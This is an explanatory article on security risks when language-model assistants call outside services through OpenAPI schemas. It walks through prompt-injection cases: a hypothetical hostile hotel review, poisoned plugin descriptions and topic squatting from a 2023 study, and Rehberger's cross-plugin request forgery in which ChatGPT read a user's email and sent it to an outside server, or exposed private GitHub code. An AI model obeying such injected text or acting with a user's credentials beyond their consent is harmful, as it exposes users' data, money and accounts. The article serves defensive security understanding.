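# Security risks of OpenAPI-defined actions in language-model assistants

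## How does an assistant call an outside service through an OpenAPI schema?

An OpenAPI-defined action connects a language-model assistant, such as ChatGPT, to an outside service, such as a hotel's booking system. It lets the assistant look up or change information in that service during a conversation. The person or company that sets up the connection, called the builder, supplies an OpenAPI schema and an authentication setting. The schema is a text file that describes the service in a standard format, and the authentication setting determines what credential, if any, accompanies each call. OpenAI brought such connections to ChatGPT in March 2023, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google offer comparable features.

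Actions raise security questions because a language model decides during the conversation when to contact a service and what data to send. In an ordinary program, a programmer makes these decisions in advance. The model bases them on the builder's descriptions, the user's messages and the results of earlier calls. Some of that text may come from an untrusted source, and the model may follow it as if it were an instruction from the user or builder, which is called prompt injection. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the post that announced the first version of actions, reported that the company's red teamers (people who attack a product to find its weaknesses) had found ways for plugins to carry out prompt injection if released without safeguards.

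### APIs and the files that describe them

An API, or application programming interface, is the part of a service that other programs use. For example, a program can send a hotel's API a short request, in a fixed format, for available rooms on certain dates and get back room numbers and prices instead of the web page a person would see. Most such APIs use HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. An HTTP request has a method, an address, some headers (lines of extra information, such as a credential) and sometimes a body. The GET method retrieves information, while POST usually sends the service data to act on, such as an order.

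Every API has its own addresses and names for things, which programmers used to learn from documentation written for people. OpenAPI puts that documentation into a form that software can read too. According to OpenAPI Initiative's *What is OpenAPI?*, the format lets humans and computers work out what a service can do without seeing its source code or watching its network traffic. It grew out of an earlier format called Swagger, which the company SmartBear donated in 2015, and the Initiative maintains it under the Linux Foundation. OpenAPI Initiative's *OpenAPI Specification v3.1.1* lists the format's uses as generating documentation, generating code and testing.

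Language models handle these files well because a schema combines exact names, addresses and data types with plain-English descriptions of what each part is for. OpenAI's *Weather.gov example*, a tutorial that connects ChatGPT to the US weather service, explains that ChatGPT relies on names and descriptions to work out which operation to call and which parameters to use. The tutorial recommends clearer descriptions if the assistant calls the wrong operation, and rewriting a parameter's description if the assistant fills in that parameter badly. Rewording a description can therefore change what the assistant does, unlike rewording a comment in a conventional program.

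### A schema for a hotel

The schema below describes an invented hotel's booking service. It defines two operations, which are things the service does on request. `searchRooms` lists free rooms, and `bookRoom` books one. The file is in YAML, which uses indentation to show which lines belong together. JSON, which uses braces instead, would work equally well.

```yaml
openapi: 3.1.0
info:
  title: Harbor Hotel
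  description: Find and book rooms at the Harbor Hotel.
  version: 1.0.0
servers:
  - url: https://api.hotel.example
paths:
  /rooms:
    get:
      operationId: searchRooms
      summary: List the rooms that are free on given dates.
      parameters:
        - name: checkIn
          in: query
          required: true
          description: Date of arrival, as year-month-day.
          schema:
            type: string
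            format: date
        - name: nights
          in: query
          required: true
          description: Number of nights.
          schema:
            type: integer
      responses:
        "200":
          description: Free rooms.
          content:
            application/json:
              schema:
                type: array
                items:
                  type: object
                  properties:
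                    roomId:
                      type: string
                    price:
                      type: number
                      description: Price per night in dollars.
                    latestReview:
                      type: string
                      description: Most recent guest review.
  /bookings:
    post:
      operationId: bookRoom
      summary: Book one room and charge the guest.
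      x-openai-isConsequential: true
      requestBody:
        required: true
        content:
          application/json:
            schema:
              type: object
              required: [roomId, checkIn, nights]
              properties:
                roomId:
                  type: string
                  description: Room ID from searchRooms.
                checkIn:
                  type: string
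                  format: date
                nights:
                  type: integer
      responses:
        "201":
          description: Booking confirmed.
```

The `openapi` line gives the version of the standard, 3.1.0, which OpenAI's weather tutorial also uses. The `info` section contains a title, a description and the builder's own version number. The description matters most because, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT uses it to judge whether the action is relevant to the user's question.

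The `servers` line holds the address of the hotel's API, and `paths` lists the places on that server that accept requests. *Creating OpenAPI Schemas for custom GPTs*, a guide from Brigham Young University, explains that the full address of a call is the server address followed by the path. A search therefore goes to `api.hotel.example/rooms` and a booking to `api.hotel.example/bookings`.

Under the path `/rooms`, `get` sets the HTTP method, and `operationId` names the operation so that the model can select it. The `summary` states the operation's purpose in English. The `parameters` are the inputs the model fills in, and the value it supplies for each is called an argument. The schema gives each parameter a name, a description and a data type, and specifies whether the call requires it. `in: query` means that the argument goes after a question mark at the end of the address.

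Under `responses`, the code 200 means success in HTTP, and the lines below it describe what the hotel sends back. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, explains in *Define OpenAPI schemas for your agent's action groups in Amazon Bedrock* that its agents use the response fields to interpret results and plan their next steps. A value from one operation, such as the hotel's `roomId`, can also serve as input to another. `latestReview` differs because a past guest wrote it and the hotel passes it on.

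`bookRoom` uses `post`, so its arguments travel in a `requestBody` rather than in the address. The lines under `properties` describe them, just as `parameters` does for a search. The code 201 means that the service has created something, in this case a booking. The consequential flag, `x-openai-isConsequential`, is OpenAI's addition to the format and determines whether ChatGPT must ask the user before every call. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* uses booking and paying for a hotel room as its example of a consequential action.

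### One booking from start to finish

Suppose a user of an assistant with this action requests a room for two nights, starting on the second Friday in March.

By then the platform (the company or software that runs the model and sends the requests) has already put the definitions of the hotel's operations into the context window, the text that the model reads before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the developer guide to the mechanism underneath actions, the definitions go into the system message, a block of text that sets up the conversation, in a syntax on which OpenAI trained the model. They take up space in the context window, and developers pay for them as input.

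That cost explains several rules that otherwise look arbitrary. In actions, OpenAI limits each operation description to 300 characters and each parameter description to 700. For function calling in general, it suggests fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn and, from GPT-5.4 onward, offers a search tool that lets the model load further definitions only when it needs them. Microsoft 365 Copilot always includes an agent's plugins if there are five or fewer. If there are more, it selects among them by comparing meanings, using only each plugin's overall description, so it may miss a useful function inside a vaguely described plugin.

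The model reads the request, finds that `searchRooms` fits, and writes a call. In simplified form:

```json
{
  "name": "searchRooms",
  "arguments": { "checkIn": "2027-03-12", "nights": 2 }
}
```

The model often has to infer arguments that the user never typed. In an example from OpenAI's *GPT Actions*, a user asks what to pack for a weekend in Washington, and ChatGPT sends the weather service a latitude of 38.9072 and a longitude of -77.0369. Because the model infers these values, they can be wrong. Developers who use function calling directly can turn on a strict mode, which OpenAI recommends and which makes arguments match the schema reliably rather than on a best-effort basis. Strict mode doesn't ensure that the values are correct, so a properly formatted date can still be the wrong day. Both OpenAI and BYU therefore advise builders not to have the model fill in any argument whose value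 they already know. BYU suggests writing the value into the schema, and OpenAI suggests passing it with code.

At this point the call is only text, and the model cannot send it to the hotel, so ordinary software has to. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the only thing language models can do out of the box is "emit text", and that acting on that text takes another process. The function-calling guide likewise includes a separate step in which the application runs its own code using the model's output.

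In this case the software belongs to the platform. It looks up `searchRooms` in the schema, takes the method, server and path from there, adds the model's arguments and sends this to the hotel:

```http
GET /rooms?checkIn=2027-03-12&nights=2 HTTP/1.1
Host: api.hotel.example
```

Much of the security depends on this gap between the model proposing a call and the platform sending it. The platform's software can refuse a call, correct it or hold it until the user agrees, and persuading the model does not change a rule written in code. But the software receives only a name and some arguments, so a call the user wanted can be identical to one the model proposed because it followed a stranger's text.

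The hotel's server treats the request like any other and answers:

```json
[
  {
    "roomId": "204",
    "price": 140,
    "latestReview": "Quiet room, good breakfast."
  }
]
```

OpenAI asks services to return raw data like this rather than finished sentences, because the model will write the reply. The platform adds the service's response to the context window and runs the model again. The model can then reply to the user or propose another call, and the loop continues for as many calls as the task needs. Here it writes a reply offering to book room 204, which is available at $140 a night.

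If the user says yes, the model proposes `bookRoom`, and after any confirmation and sign-in the platform sends the second request:

```http
POST /bookings HTTP/1.1
Host: api.hotel.example
Authorization: Bearer <the user's access token>
Content-Type: application/json

{ "roomId": "204", "checkIn": "2027-03-12", "nights": 2 }
```

The room number in this request came from the hotel's earlier answer. OpenAI's weather example works the same way. The first call returns a forecast office, LWX, and the grid position 97, 71, and the assistant passes all three values directly into the second call, though few users would know what they mean. Text that a service returns can therefore become an argument in a later request, including one that spends money.

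The 2023 plugins followed essentially the same cycle. Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023), in *LLM Platform Security*, traced it for the travel site Kayak, whose schema offered an operation called `searchFlights`. They noted that users and plugins interact through the platform, except at a few moments such as logging in to the service.

### Credentials and documented limits

The hotel lets anyone search but requires users to identify themselves to book. A single action can support both, because it can combine one type of authentication with operations that need none. OpenAI's *GPT Action authentication* describes three settings for builders.

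- None, the default: the platform sends no credential.
- API key: the platform sends a secret key that the builder entered, and individual users do not sign in.
- OAuth: each user signs in to the service, and the platform sends that user's token with each call.

OAuth is a standard that lets a user allow one service to act on their account at another without sharing their password. The hotel uses it for `bookRoom`, so the second request above has an `Authorization` line.

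According to OpenAI, each request ChatGPT sends and each response it receives must be under 100,000 characters and contain only text, and calls time out after 45 seconds. If a service repeatedly returns overload errors, ChatGPT slows its requests. All traffic must be encrypted with TLS 1.2 or later and use port 443 and a valid public certificate. OpenAI also publishes the range of addresses its calls come from, so a service can accept calls only from those addresses.

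The domains in an OAuth sign-in must match the domain of the action's main operations, with exceptions for Google, Microsoft and Adobe. In business and university workspaces, administrators can also restrict actions to an allowlist of permitted domains, and the platform refuses calls to any others. According to OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs*, no custom action runs if the list is empty.

OpenAI's production notes rule out custom headers, but its configuration page lists a custom header as one way to send an API key. Sending the key is probably an exception to that rule.

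Most of these limits keep the product reliable but do little to protect against a hostile service. A hundred thousand characters is roughly 16,000 English words, which leaves ample room for misleading text in a hotel review. TLS prevents outsiders from reading or altering traffic in transit, but it doesn't guarantee that the service is trustworthy or that everything it sends originated with it.

### From plugins to actions, and beyond OpenAI

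OpenAI announced the first plugins on March 23, 2023, with twelve outside companies, including Expedia, Kayak and OpenTable, and opened them to a small group of users. Unlike later actions, a 2023 plugin also had a manifest, a short file with the plugin's name, its authentication type, a link to its OpenAPI schema and two descriptions, one for people and one for the model. Iqbal and colleagues based their analysis on 268 plugins that were in the store by June 6 of that year.

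On November 6, 2023, OpenAI launched GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that anyone could build without writing code (*Introducing GPTs*, 2023). Connections to outside services became part of GPTs and were renamed actions, and a builder could define an action by reusing an existing plugin manifest. *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's forum, set March 19, 2024 as the end of new plugin conversations and April 9 as the end of existing ones. Iqbal and colleagues point out that actions kept a similar structure, so much of what researchers learned from the 2023 plugins also applies to actions. Custom GPTs are due for standard retirement on December 11, 2026, in favor of a different product that OpenAI has also named plugins.

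Other companies adopted the same file format. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, builders can add API plugins to what Microsoft calls declarative agents. Microsoft's *What are API plugins for declarative agents?* explains that a plugin describes where an API is and how the agent should authenticate. The process Microsoft documents closely resembles the hotel booking, and it spells out two steps that happen before the request leaves for a server outside Microsoft 365. The agent asks the user for permission to send the data, and the plugin gets any key or token it needs from a separate token store.

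Google Cloud's *OpenAPI tools* describes the equivalent in CX Agent Studio, Google's product for building customer-service agents. Each tool there can have only one operation, so the hotel would need two tools. A builder can also mark a parameter, such as a session ID, for the platform to fill in from its own records, so the model doesn't supply that value.

Amazon's Bedrock Agents, launched in November 2023, accepted OpenAPI schemas directly. Amazon closed the service to new customers on July 30, 2026 and now directs them to a successor called AgentCore, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*. AgentCore still accepts OpenAPI 3.0 and 3.1 files and converts them for use with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol through which assistants discover and call tools offered by a server. According to AWS's *OpenAPI schema targets*, the `operationId` becomes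 the name of the MCP tool, and Amazon's gateway translates each MCP request into HTTP. An assistant connected this way would find a tool named `bookRoom`, and the hotel would still receive an ordinary POST request.

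## Who controls each part of a call, and where should trust stop?

The builder, the model and the platform each supplied part of the request that books room 204. A past guest may also have influenced it, because the model had just read that guest's review. Any of these contributions can be wrong, by mistake or on purpose, and the harm often falls on someone other than the contributor.

The table below divides the booking into seven parts. "At run time" means during the conversation, after the builder has set up the action.

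| Part of the call | Who writes it | Who else can influence it at run time | Who is harmed if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server address (`api.hotel.example`) | The builder | Nobody in the chat, but whoever controls the domain name decides which machine it leads to | The user, whose data goes to the wrong place; the platform, if the address leads into its own network |
| Operation (`searchRooms` or `bookRoom`) | The builder lists the operations and the model picks one | The user, and anyone else whose text the model has read | The user, who may pay for an unwanted room; the hotel, which gets false bookings |
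| Descriptions ("Book one room and charge the guest") | The builder | Normally nobody, though the builder can edit them later | The user, if the model picks the wrong operation or sends too much |
| Arguments (`roomId`, `checkIn`, `nights`) | The model | The user, the builder through the descriptions, the hotel through earlier responses, and guests through their reviews | The user; the hotel, if its software trusts them |
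| Credential (the user's access token) | The hotel issues it at sign-in and the platform attaches it | Nobody can alter it by writing text, but whoever steers the model affects what it is used for | The owner of the account |
| Approval | The builder sets the consequential flag and the user answers | The model, which fills in the details that the user approves | The user |
| Response (rooms, prices, reviews) | The hotel | Guests who write reviews, and anyone else whose text the hotel passes on | The user, and any service the model calls next |

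When an action uses OAuth, the builder enters the address of the sign-in page and the scope, the set of permissions the assistant will request. The builder therefore influences how much of the user's hotel account the token can access. The builder also sets the consequential flag. According to OpenAI, a value of `false` gives users an "Always allow" button, and a careless or dishonest builder could set that value on an operation that spends money. The builder may not have written the schema, since the editor can import one from a web address.

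Text has less direct effect on the credential than on any other part of a call. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), which covers the apps and MCP connections that are replacing actions, says that the platform keeps credentials out of the model's prompts. An attacker therefore has little chance of getting the model to reveal a token. But the model can still cause the platform to use the token, without reading it, by proposing a call to `bookRoom`.

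### Four kinds of attacker

A dishonest builder could publish an assistant called Harbor Hotel and enter the address of a server that has nothing to do with the hotel. If the builder also runs that server, the model may send parts of the conversation to the builder as arguments, even though OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* says that builders cannot view users' conversations. The same help page says that OpenAI does not audit or control how outside services use or store data, and tells users to choose only GPTs whose services they trust.

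A service can be dishonest or compromised even when the builder is honest. Someone who broke into the hotel's server would receive every argument and token sent to it and could write any response. In the 2023 plugins, the developer who wrote the plugin also hosted it, so builder and service were usually the same party. With actions, a builder can connect a GPT to an API that someone else runs, as OpenAI's weather tutorial does, and then neither party can vouch for the other.

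A dishonest user controls only the chat messages but can still misuse the access a builder gives the assistant. If the hotel had given the builder one API key that could read every guest's booking, any user could ask the assistant for someone else's. Users can also often find out how an assistant works. In *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025) extracted the builders' hidden instructions from popular GPTs in more than 80% of attempts and obtained the contents of custom tools and uploaded files in every attempt. Builders should therefore assume that users can read the schema. BYU's advice to write known values into it makes sense for a hotel's branch number but not for a password.

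The last attacker is an outsider who only writes text that the model will read, such as the guest who left a review. This person needs no account with the platform and no access to the hotel's code. Wu and colleagues distinguish between text that a tool fetches during the chat, such as a web page or an API response, and text in files added to the assistant's stored knowledge. They group an outsider who plants text in a response with someone who controls the service that sends it. For actions, it helps to separate the two because the service also receives the user's data and token, while the outsider has to get the model to do something with them.

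### What 268 plugins could have done

The 2023 study by Iqbal and colleagues is still a useful early account of these conflicts, although the product it examined has closed. The three researchers started with known attacks on websites, phones and smart-home devices, and kept those that were possible given what plugins, users and platforms could do. They then looked for new attacks by considering what an attacker might want and how they could get it. They met several times over two months to revise the list.

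To check their list of attacks against real plugins, the researchers downloaded the manifests of the 268 plugins then in OpenAI's store and fetched the API schemas and privacy policies. They read the manifests and schemas by hand, noting what each plugin did, what data it collected and whether it required an account. If a plugin looked capable of one of these attacks, they installed it in ChatGPT and tried the relevant feature. They changed the list when they found something new or found that a supposed attack would not work. The work ran until July 31 and included a few plugins from later dates.

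The researchers sorted the attacks by the two parties involved: a plugin and a user, a plugin and the platform, or two plugins. The largest counts were these:

| Parties | What an attacker could try to do | Plugins with the potential |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin and user | Manipulate users | 37 |
| Plugin and user | Collect excessive user data | 35 |
| Plugin and user | Take over a user's account on another service | 27 |
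| Plugin and platform | Take over the model or a ChatGPT session | 6 |
| Two plugins | Capture all requests on a topic | 14 |
| Two plugins | Capture requests meant for another plugin | 12 |

For each of the remaining goals, they counted at most two plugins or gave no number. A plugin can appear under more than one goal, so adding the counts does not give the total number of risky plugins.

These figures measure potential for harm, and Iqbal and colleagues stress that they did not carry out any attacks. They asked what each plugin could do if its developer were hostile. A worrying feature might come from a bug, a vague interface or a legitimate purpose. For example, the two plugins they classed as able to take over a user's machine both offered remote server management, which requires access to the servers. One of them asked users for a password or private key, which is dangerous to give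 to a stranger even if the stranger means no harm.

Intent was just as hard to judge for two plugins the researchers found, both named Upskillr, which had the same code but different hosts. One host's website clearly matched the plugin's purpose, but the other host's service did not respond, and the researchers could not establish whether its owner was malicious. They did not test OpenAI's review process by submitting a hostile plugin, because it might have hurt real users. They noted that OpenAI reportedly had one person reviewing all published plugins.

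The study also treated the platform as a possible attacker, since it handles everything that passes between users and services. A platform could log a service's data or answer in its place. The study recorded one case of a platform answering for a service, and it looked accidental. ChatGPT recommended shoes from a beauty marketplace that very likely did not sell any, probably because the model had made up the response.

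Iqbal and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI before publishing. OpenAI concluded that the issues did not pose a security risk to the platform. It suggested reporting problems with the model itself, such as invented answers, through a separate channel, and the researchers did. They also replied that the issues put users, plugins and the platform at risk and that OpenAI should take them seriously. At least one plugin's vendor had also reported its problem to OpenAI, because only OpenAI could fix it, but according to the researchers OpenAI had not fixed it.

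The two sides were partly answering different questions. Most of the larger counts concern harm to users, and a plugin can collect too much data without weakening OpenAI's own systems. But the six plugins that could take over a session are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's answer, even if few of them were a serious danger in practice.

In 2023, every plugin a user enabled ran in the same conversation, so each could affect requests meant for the others. With GPTs, the builder chooses which actions to combine. But users can still bring a GPT into an ongoing ChatGPT conversation by typing @ and its name, and according to OpenAI the conversation keeps its existing context. Text from an earlier source can therefore still be in the model's context when it calls the new GPT's service.

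### The confused deputy

Computer security specialists call the central difficulty the confused deputy problem, a name that long predates language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told what he called a nearly true story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler translates code written by people into instructions for the machine. Users could name a file where this one would write debugging information. The staff had also given it permission to write to its own directory so that it could record statistics in a file there.

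The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write debugging information there. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write to that file. It did, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Every program had followed its rules. The code that wrote the debugging file was correct until the staff gave the compiler extra permission. Checking the file name would not have been a good fix, because some users had legitimate reasons to write to that directory, and it held other sensitive files. Hardy explained that the compiler was a deputy, acting for both the user who ran it and the staff who installed it. It had authority from each but no way to specify which authority it was using.

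Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. Under that design, the user passes the program a capability for the debugging file instead of typing the file's name. A user who has no right to change the billing file has no capability for it and so cannot pass one to the program.

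An assistant that can use credentials fits Hardy's description closely. In the hotel example, the platform holds the user's token and the model reads a stranger's review. If the model follows an instruction in the review and proposes `bookRoom`, the platform attaches the token and the hotel receives a valid request from a real customer, even though the reviewer had no right to spend that customer's money. Like Tymshare's operating system, the hotel's server checks a request's authority but cannot determine who prompted it.

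*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies three differences between these assistants and the compiler. The model's decision depends on the text it receives and involves chance, so the same request may succeed once and fail the next time. Authority passes through a longer chain of people, companies and programs. The hostile request arrives inside a document, email or tool response instead of as an explicit command. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to summarize invoices in an inbox. One message requests a payment, and the assistant passes the request to a second assistant that handles finance without mentioning that the user allowed only reading. The payment service finds a valid credential and makes the payment.

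*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack more narrowly, as one in which an agent accesses something for a user when the agent is permitted to access it but the user is not. In the paper's example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an assistant that has access to show everyone's salary.

That definition covers the hotel guest who uses the builder's powerful API key to look up other people's bookings. It does not cover the hostile review, because there the user is allowed to book rooms and the reviewer is the one without authority. If each user signs in with OAuth and the hotel enforces that user's permissions, the assistant can no longer read other guests' bookings. But the hostile review still works, because it exploits the token of a user who is allowed to book.

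Hardy's remedy is also harder to apply to a model. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Databases can keep commands separate from data, but a model processes both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. For this reason, David C argues, developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but can only reduce the risk from a model. Training a model to give the user's words priority over a review makes a mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out, whereas a missing capability stops the request.

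### Where trust should stop

A trust boundary is a point where a request or data passes between two parties and one of them must check something instead of simply trusting the other. Actions have four such boundaries, which follow from the control table and the four attackers.

**The platform should not trust the builder's addresses.** It has to decide for itself where its servers may connect, because they may be able to reach internal systems that the builder cannot. A builder who enters the address of such a system could trick the platform's servers into sending requests to it, an attack known as server-side request forgery (SSRF). This is another case of a confused deputy, in which the builder exploits the platform's network access.

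**Users should not have to trust the builder's account of what is sent.** The builder writes the assistant's public description and links to a privacy policy, which OpenAI requires for public GPTs with actions. Neither the description nor the policy determines what the model puts into a call. Iqbal and colleagues pointed out that a developer of a 2023 plugin could mislead people into installing it by showing them a different description from the one the model read. The platform assembles the request, so it is best placed to show users what will leave the conversation.

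**The service should not treat the model's arguments as proof of who is asking.** Suppose the hotel added an operation that looks up bookings by email address. Any user could type another guest's address, and the model would pass it as an argument. The hotel should identify the guest from the access token and return only that guest's bookings. If all users share one API key, the hotel cannot tell them apart this way, so everything the key permits must be safe for every user.

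A request's address can show that it came from ChatGPT but not which user made it, because all users' requests can come from the same published range. The newer MCP connections can use a certificate to prove that ChatGPT is calling, but OpenAI cautions that this does not replace checks on the user's identity and permissions. The service must still validate each token and apply its own access rules before it acts. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* guide also tells plugin developers to check all inputs on the server "even if the model provided them". For the hotel, that means confirming that room 204 exists and is free, and that the number of nights is sensible.

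**The model's output should never count as authorization.** If the model writes that the user has agreed to a booking, that doesn't prove the user agreed, because a malicious review the model read may have prompted the statement. Evidence of agreement has to come from outside the model, such as a button press that the platform records, and permission has to come from the service's own rules.

David C repeats a stricter rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. In the hotel example, reading a review would leave the assistant with the privileges of an anonymous reviewer, who cannot book a room for the user. Because `searchRooms` returns a review with every room, the assistant could not book a room after searching. The hotel could avoid this by leaving reviews out of its search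 results, though this would inconvenience guests who want to read them.

Even without that rule, the boundary is hard to maintain because people give assistants loose instructions and expect them to work out the details. A user who says "book the quiet one" has agreed to a booking, but the model fills in the room and dates. The user's approval should therefore apply to the exact request that the platform is about to send. That approval would still be incomplete with the hotel's schema, because `bookRoom` has no price argument. A confirmation screen built only from its arguments would show the room, the date and the number of nights, but not the price.

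## How can untrusted text steer the calls a model makes?

A hostile guest could write a review of room 204 that looks like a notice from the hotel and asks the assistant to book the most expensive suite. If the model treats the review as an instruction rather than as information, the user may end up paying for the suite.

Untrusted text can reach the model through service responses, descriptions in a schema, or web pages and documents that the assistant reads during the same chat.

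### Why the model cannot simply ignore it

A language model reads everything in its context window as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. Platforms add markers that show where each part came from, and companies train their models to give the builder's and the user's words priority over text from a service. But the markers are also part of the input, and the model learned from examples to respect them. Nothing outside that training stops the words of a review from affecting what the model writes next.

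A programmer cannot give the model a review purely as data, as they can with a database. To summarize the review, the model has to process its meaning, and the same processing lets the review influence the next call.

A rule against following any instruction outside the user's messages would make the assistant much less useful. A user may ask it to work through a to-do list in a document. A hotel's API may return a note that guests must choose a bed type before booking, which a good assistant would then ask about. Such instructions can look exactly like an attack. The only difference is that the user would want the assistant to act on them, and the model has to infer this.

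Iqbal and colleagues traced much of the difficulty to plugins' reliance on ordinary language. Conventional apps define what they do in a restricted programming language, while the 2023 plugins described their functions in English, which ChatGPT could interpret too broadly or too narrowly. An instruction that was reasonable while the user was using a plugin could also become unreasonable once the conversation moved on.

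An attack succeeds only if the attacker fools the model, the assistant has access to an operation that is useful to the attacker, and the platform, the service and the user all let the call through. If the assistant can only search for rooms, a hostile review can do little more than mislead the person who reads its answer.

### Poisoned descriptions

Descriptions are an awkward case because builders are supposed to use them to influence which operation the model chooses. A description is poisoned when its author uses that influence for something the user did not ask for. The description enters the context window before the user's first message and stays there even if the assistant never calls the service.

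In the 2023 plugin store, Iqbal and colleagues found a mild example called AMZPRO, which helped sellers write Amazon product descriptions. The plugin's description included an instruction to always reply in English. ChatGPT normally answers in the language of the question, but when the researchers enabled AMZPRO and wrote in Urdu, it answered in English. It kept to English for the rest of the session, even though it never used the plugin.

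The researchers called this a session hijack. AMZPRO's author may only have wanted product listings in English, but because enabled plugins shared a conversation, an instruction meant for one task affected everything else in it. A hostile author could use the same method to collect a user's chat history or give misleading answers. The researchers proposed isolating plugins from one another, but they considered doing this while still letting plugins work together a key challenge.

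A description can also attract requests meant for another service. Iqbal and colleagues called this functionality squatting, whether or not the description's author intended it. Lexi Shopper, for example, recommended products from Amazon and had the word "Amazon" in its description. ChatGPT sent it shopping requests even when the user had specified that no third-party service should be involved.

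In a second case, the beauty marketplace Tira had its own plugin, and another company's plugin, Jio, also let people shop there. When the researchers enabled both and specified that they wanted to shop from Tira, ChatGPT sent the request to Jio instead.

The description of Expedia's plugin contained a command, partly in capital letters, to use Expedia for any travel question. The researchers called this attempt to claim a whole subject "topic squatting." When they enabled the plugin alongside ones from Trip.com and Klook and asked about travel, ChatGPT used Expedia without asking which company they preferred. They did not describe a comparison with a neutrally worded Expedia plugin, so ChatGPT might have made the same choice without the command.

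Expedia is an established travel company and presumably wanted bookings. Its case shows that marketing differs little from manipulation when a sales pitch goes straight to the software that makes the choice. This can harm a rival that loses a customer, or a user whose travel plans go to a company they did not choose. Iqbal and colleagues wanted platforms to develop less ambiguous ways to describe what plugins do, and expected squatting to be harder to prevent in ordinary language than in web addresses.

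All of these cases are demonstrations in 2023 versions of ChatGPT. They show that a description could redirect calls or change a session, but not how often this would succeed, and newer models may respond differently. One builder now chooses all the actions in a GPT, so rival companies have less opportunity to compete for its calls. The problem can return when an assistant chooses among tools from many suppliers, or when a builder imports another company's schema without reading its descriptions.

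Iqbal and colleagues warned that a plugin's developer could pass review with a harmless description and replace it later. OpenAI said it would remove plugins that changed. The researchers suggested that platforms host the plugins' code themselves, as established app platforms do, so that every update would go through review. Freezing only the description would be simpler, but it would not control what the service sends back during a chat.

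### Instructions and false data in responses

A service's response is harder to review in advance than a description, because it can change with every call. The hotel's search results depend on the dates, the available rooms and the latest reviews, so a reviewer could test the service many times without seeing a response that causes harm.

According to Iqbal and colleagues, a hostile response could contain instructions for the model or a link to a page that contains them. It could direct the model to send all later questions on a topic to the same service, or to divert requests meant for a competitor.

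An action's response stays in the conversation after the model has answered, so a review that the assistant reads during a search can influence a booking several messages later. Wu and colleagues point out that text already in a chat can override the effect of the builder's hidden instructions without altering them. Checking those instructions would therefore not show the builder why the assistant behaves differently.

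Responses can also steer a call without containing any instructions. For example, an attacker who has broken into the hotel's server could swap the `roomId` values of a cheap room and a suite. When the user chooses the cheap room, the model follows the request by copying the listed `roomId` into `bookRoom`, and the hotel charges for the suite.

Iqbal and colleagues described a version of this attack between plugins. When a request needs several plugins, one can return altered data that the model then passes to the next. They compared it to a man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone secretly changes messages between two parties. A filter that searches responses for commands would miss the altered data. Catching it requires checking the value itself, for example by comparing the price of the chosen room with the amount about to be charged.

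### Web pages and cross-plugin request forgery

An outsider can also plant text on a web page. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, showed in May 2023 how damaging this could be. In an early test described in his post *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, ChatGPT opened a web page that contained a request to search for flights, then ran the search with Expedia's plugin, even though the user had not asked about flights.

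Rehberger called this cross-plugin request forgery, after cross-site request forgery, an older attack in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another system that trusts the browser. His example of the older attack was a page that changes the firewall settings on the visitor's home router. The browser is a confused deputy in that case, and ChatGPT had become one too.

An unwanted flight search does little damage, so Rehberger looked for a plugin with more access and chose one from Zapier, a company that connects software services. Users could give the plugin access to their email, Google Drive, Slack and other accounts through OAuth. In his demonstration, ChatGPT used a browsing plugin to open a page he had prepared. The model followed the instructions on the page and read the user's latest email through Zapier. It then used the browsing plugin to send a summary of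 the email to an outside server.

Both plugins carried out the requests ChatGPT sent. The flaw was that text arriving through one plugin could trigger a call to another with the user's authority. According to Rehberger, an attacker needed to control only some of the text on the web page, not own the page. A comment or review could therefore be enough.

Zapier quickly added a confirmation step that required the user to authenticate. Rehberger stressed the authentication because, without it, an attacker might get ChatGPT to approve the request by following a confirmation link in the chat. The change protected users of Zapier's plugin, but every other developer of a powerful plugin still had to find and fix the same problem.

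Rehberger collected details of all 445 plugins that OpenAI had approved by then and picked out the 51 that used OAuth, since those probably acted for users or read private data. Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* reports that he sampled "a few" of them and found more with the same weakness. Possible consequences included exposed personal data, stolen secrets and remote code execution. He did not report how many plugins he tried or how many failed, so his findings do not show how common the flaw was among the 51.

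One of the vulnerable plugins was Chat with Code, which connected ChatGPT to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Rehberger showed that a web page could use it to steal private code or make all of a user's private projects public. OpenAI's published criteria ruled out plugins that acted without the user's confirmation, and Rehberger concluded that OpenAI was not enforcing them. He had contacted the company at least four times about such problems, with little response, and some plugin developers had not answered his emails.

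An apparent accident seems to have done more to get Chat with Code removed. A Reddit user who had enabled both Chat with Code and a plugin for reading links reported that ChatGPT had posted a GitHub issue (a public note about a problem or task) without being asked. The topic reached the front page of Hacker News, a technology forum. Within hours, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, OpenAI removed the plugin from its store because it did not require confirmation, though other plugins remained vulnerable.

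In the older web attack, browsers normally prevent a hostile page from reading another site's reply, so the attacker is usually limited to changing something. ChatGPT, however, could pass on what it read, which, as Rehberger noted, made read-only operations dangerous as well. An operation that only lists a guest's bookings can therefore expose private data if the model can also contact a server that the attacker controls.

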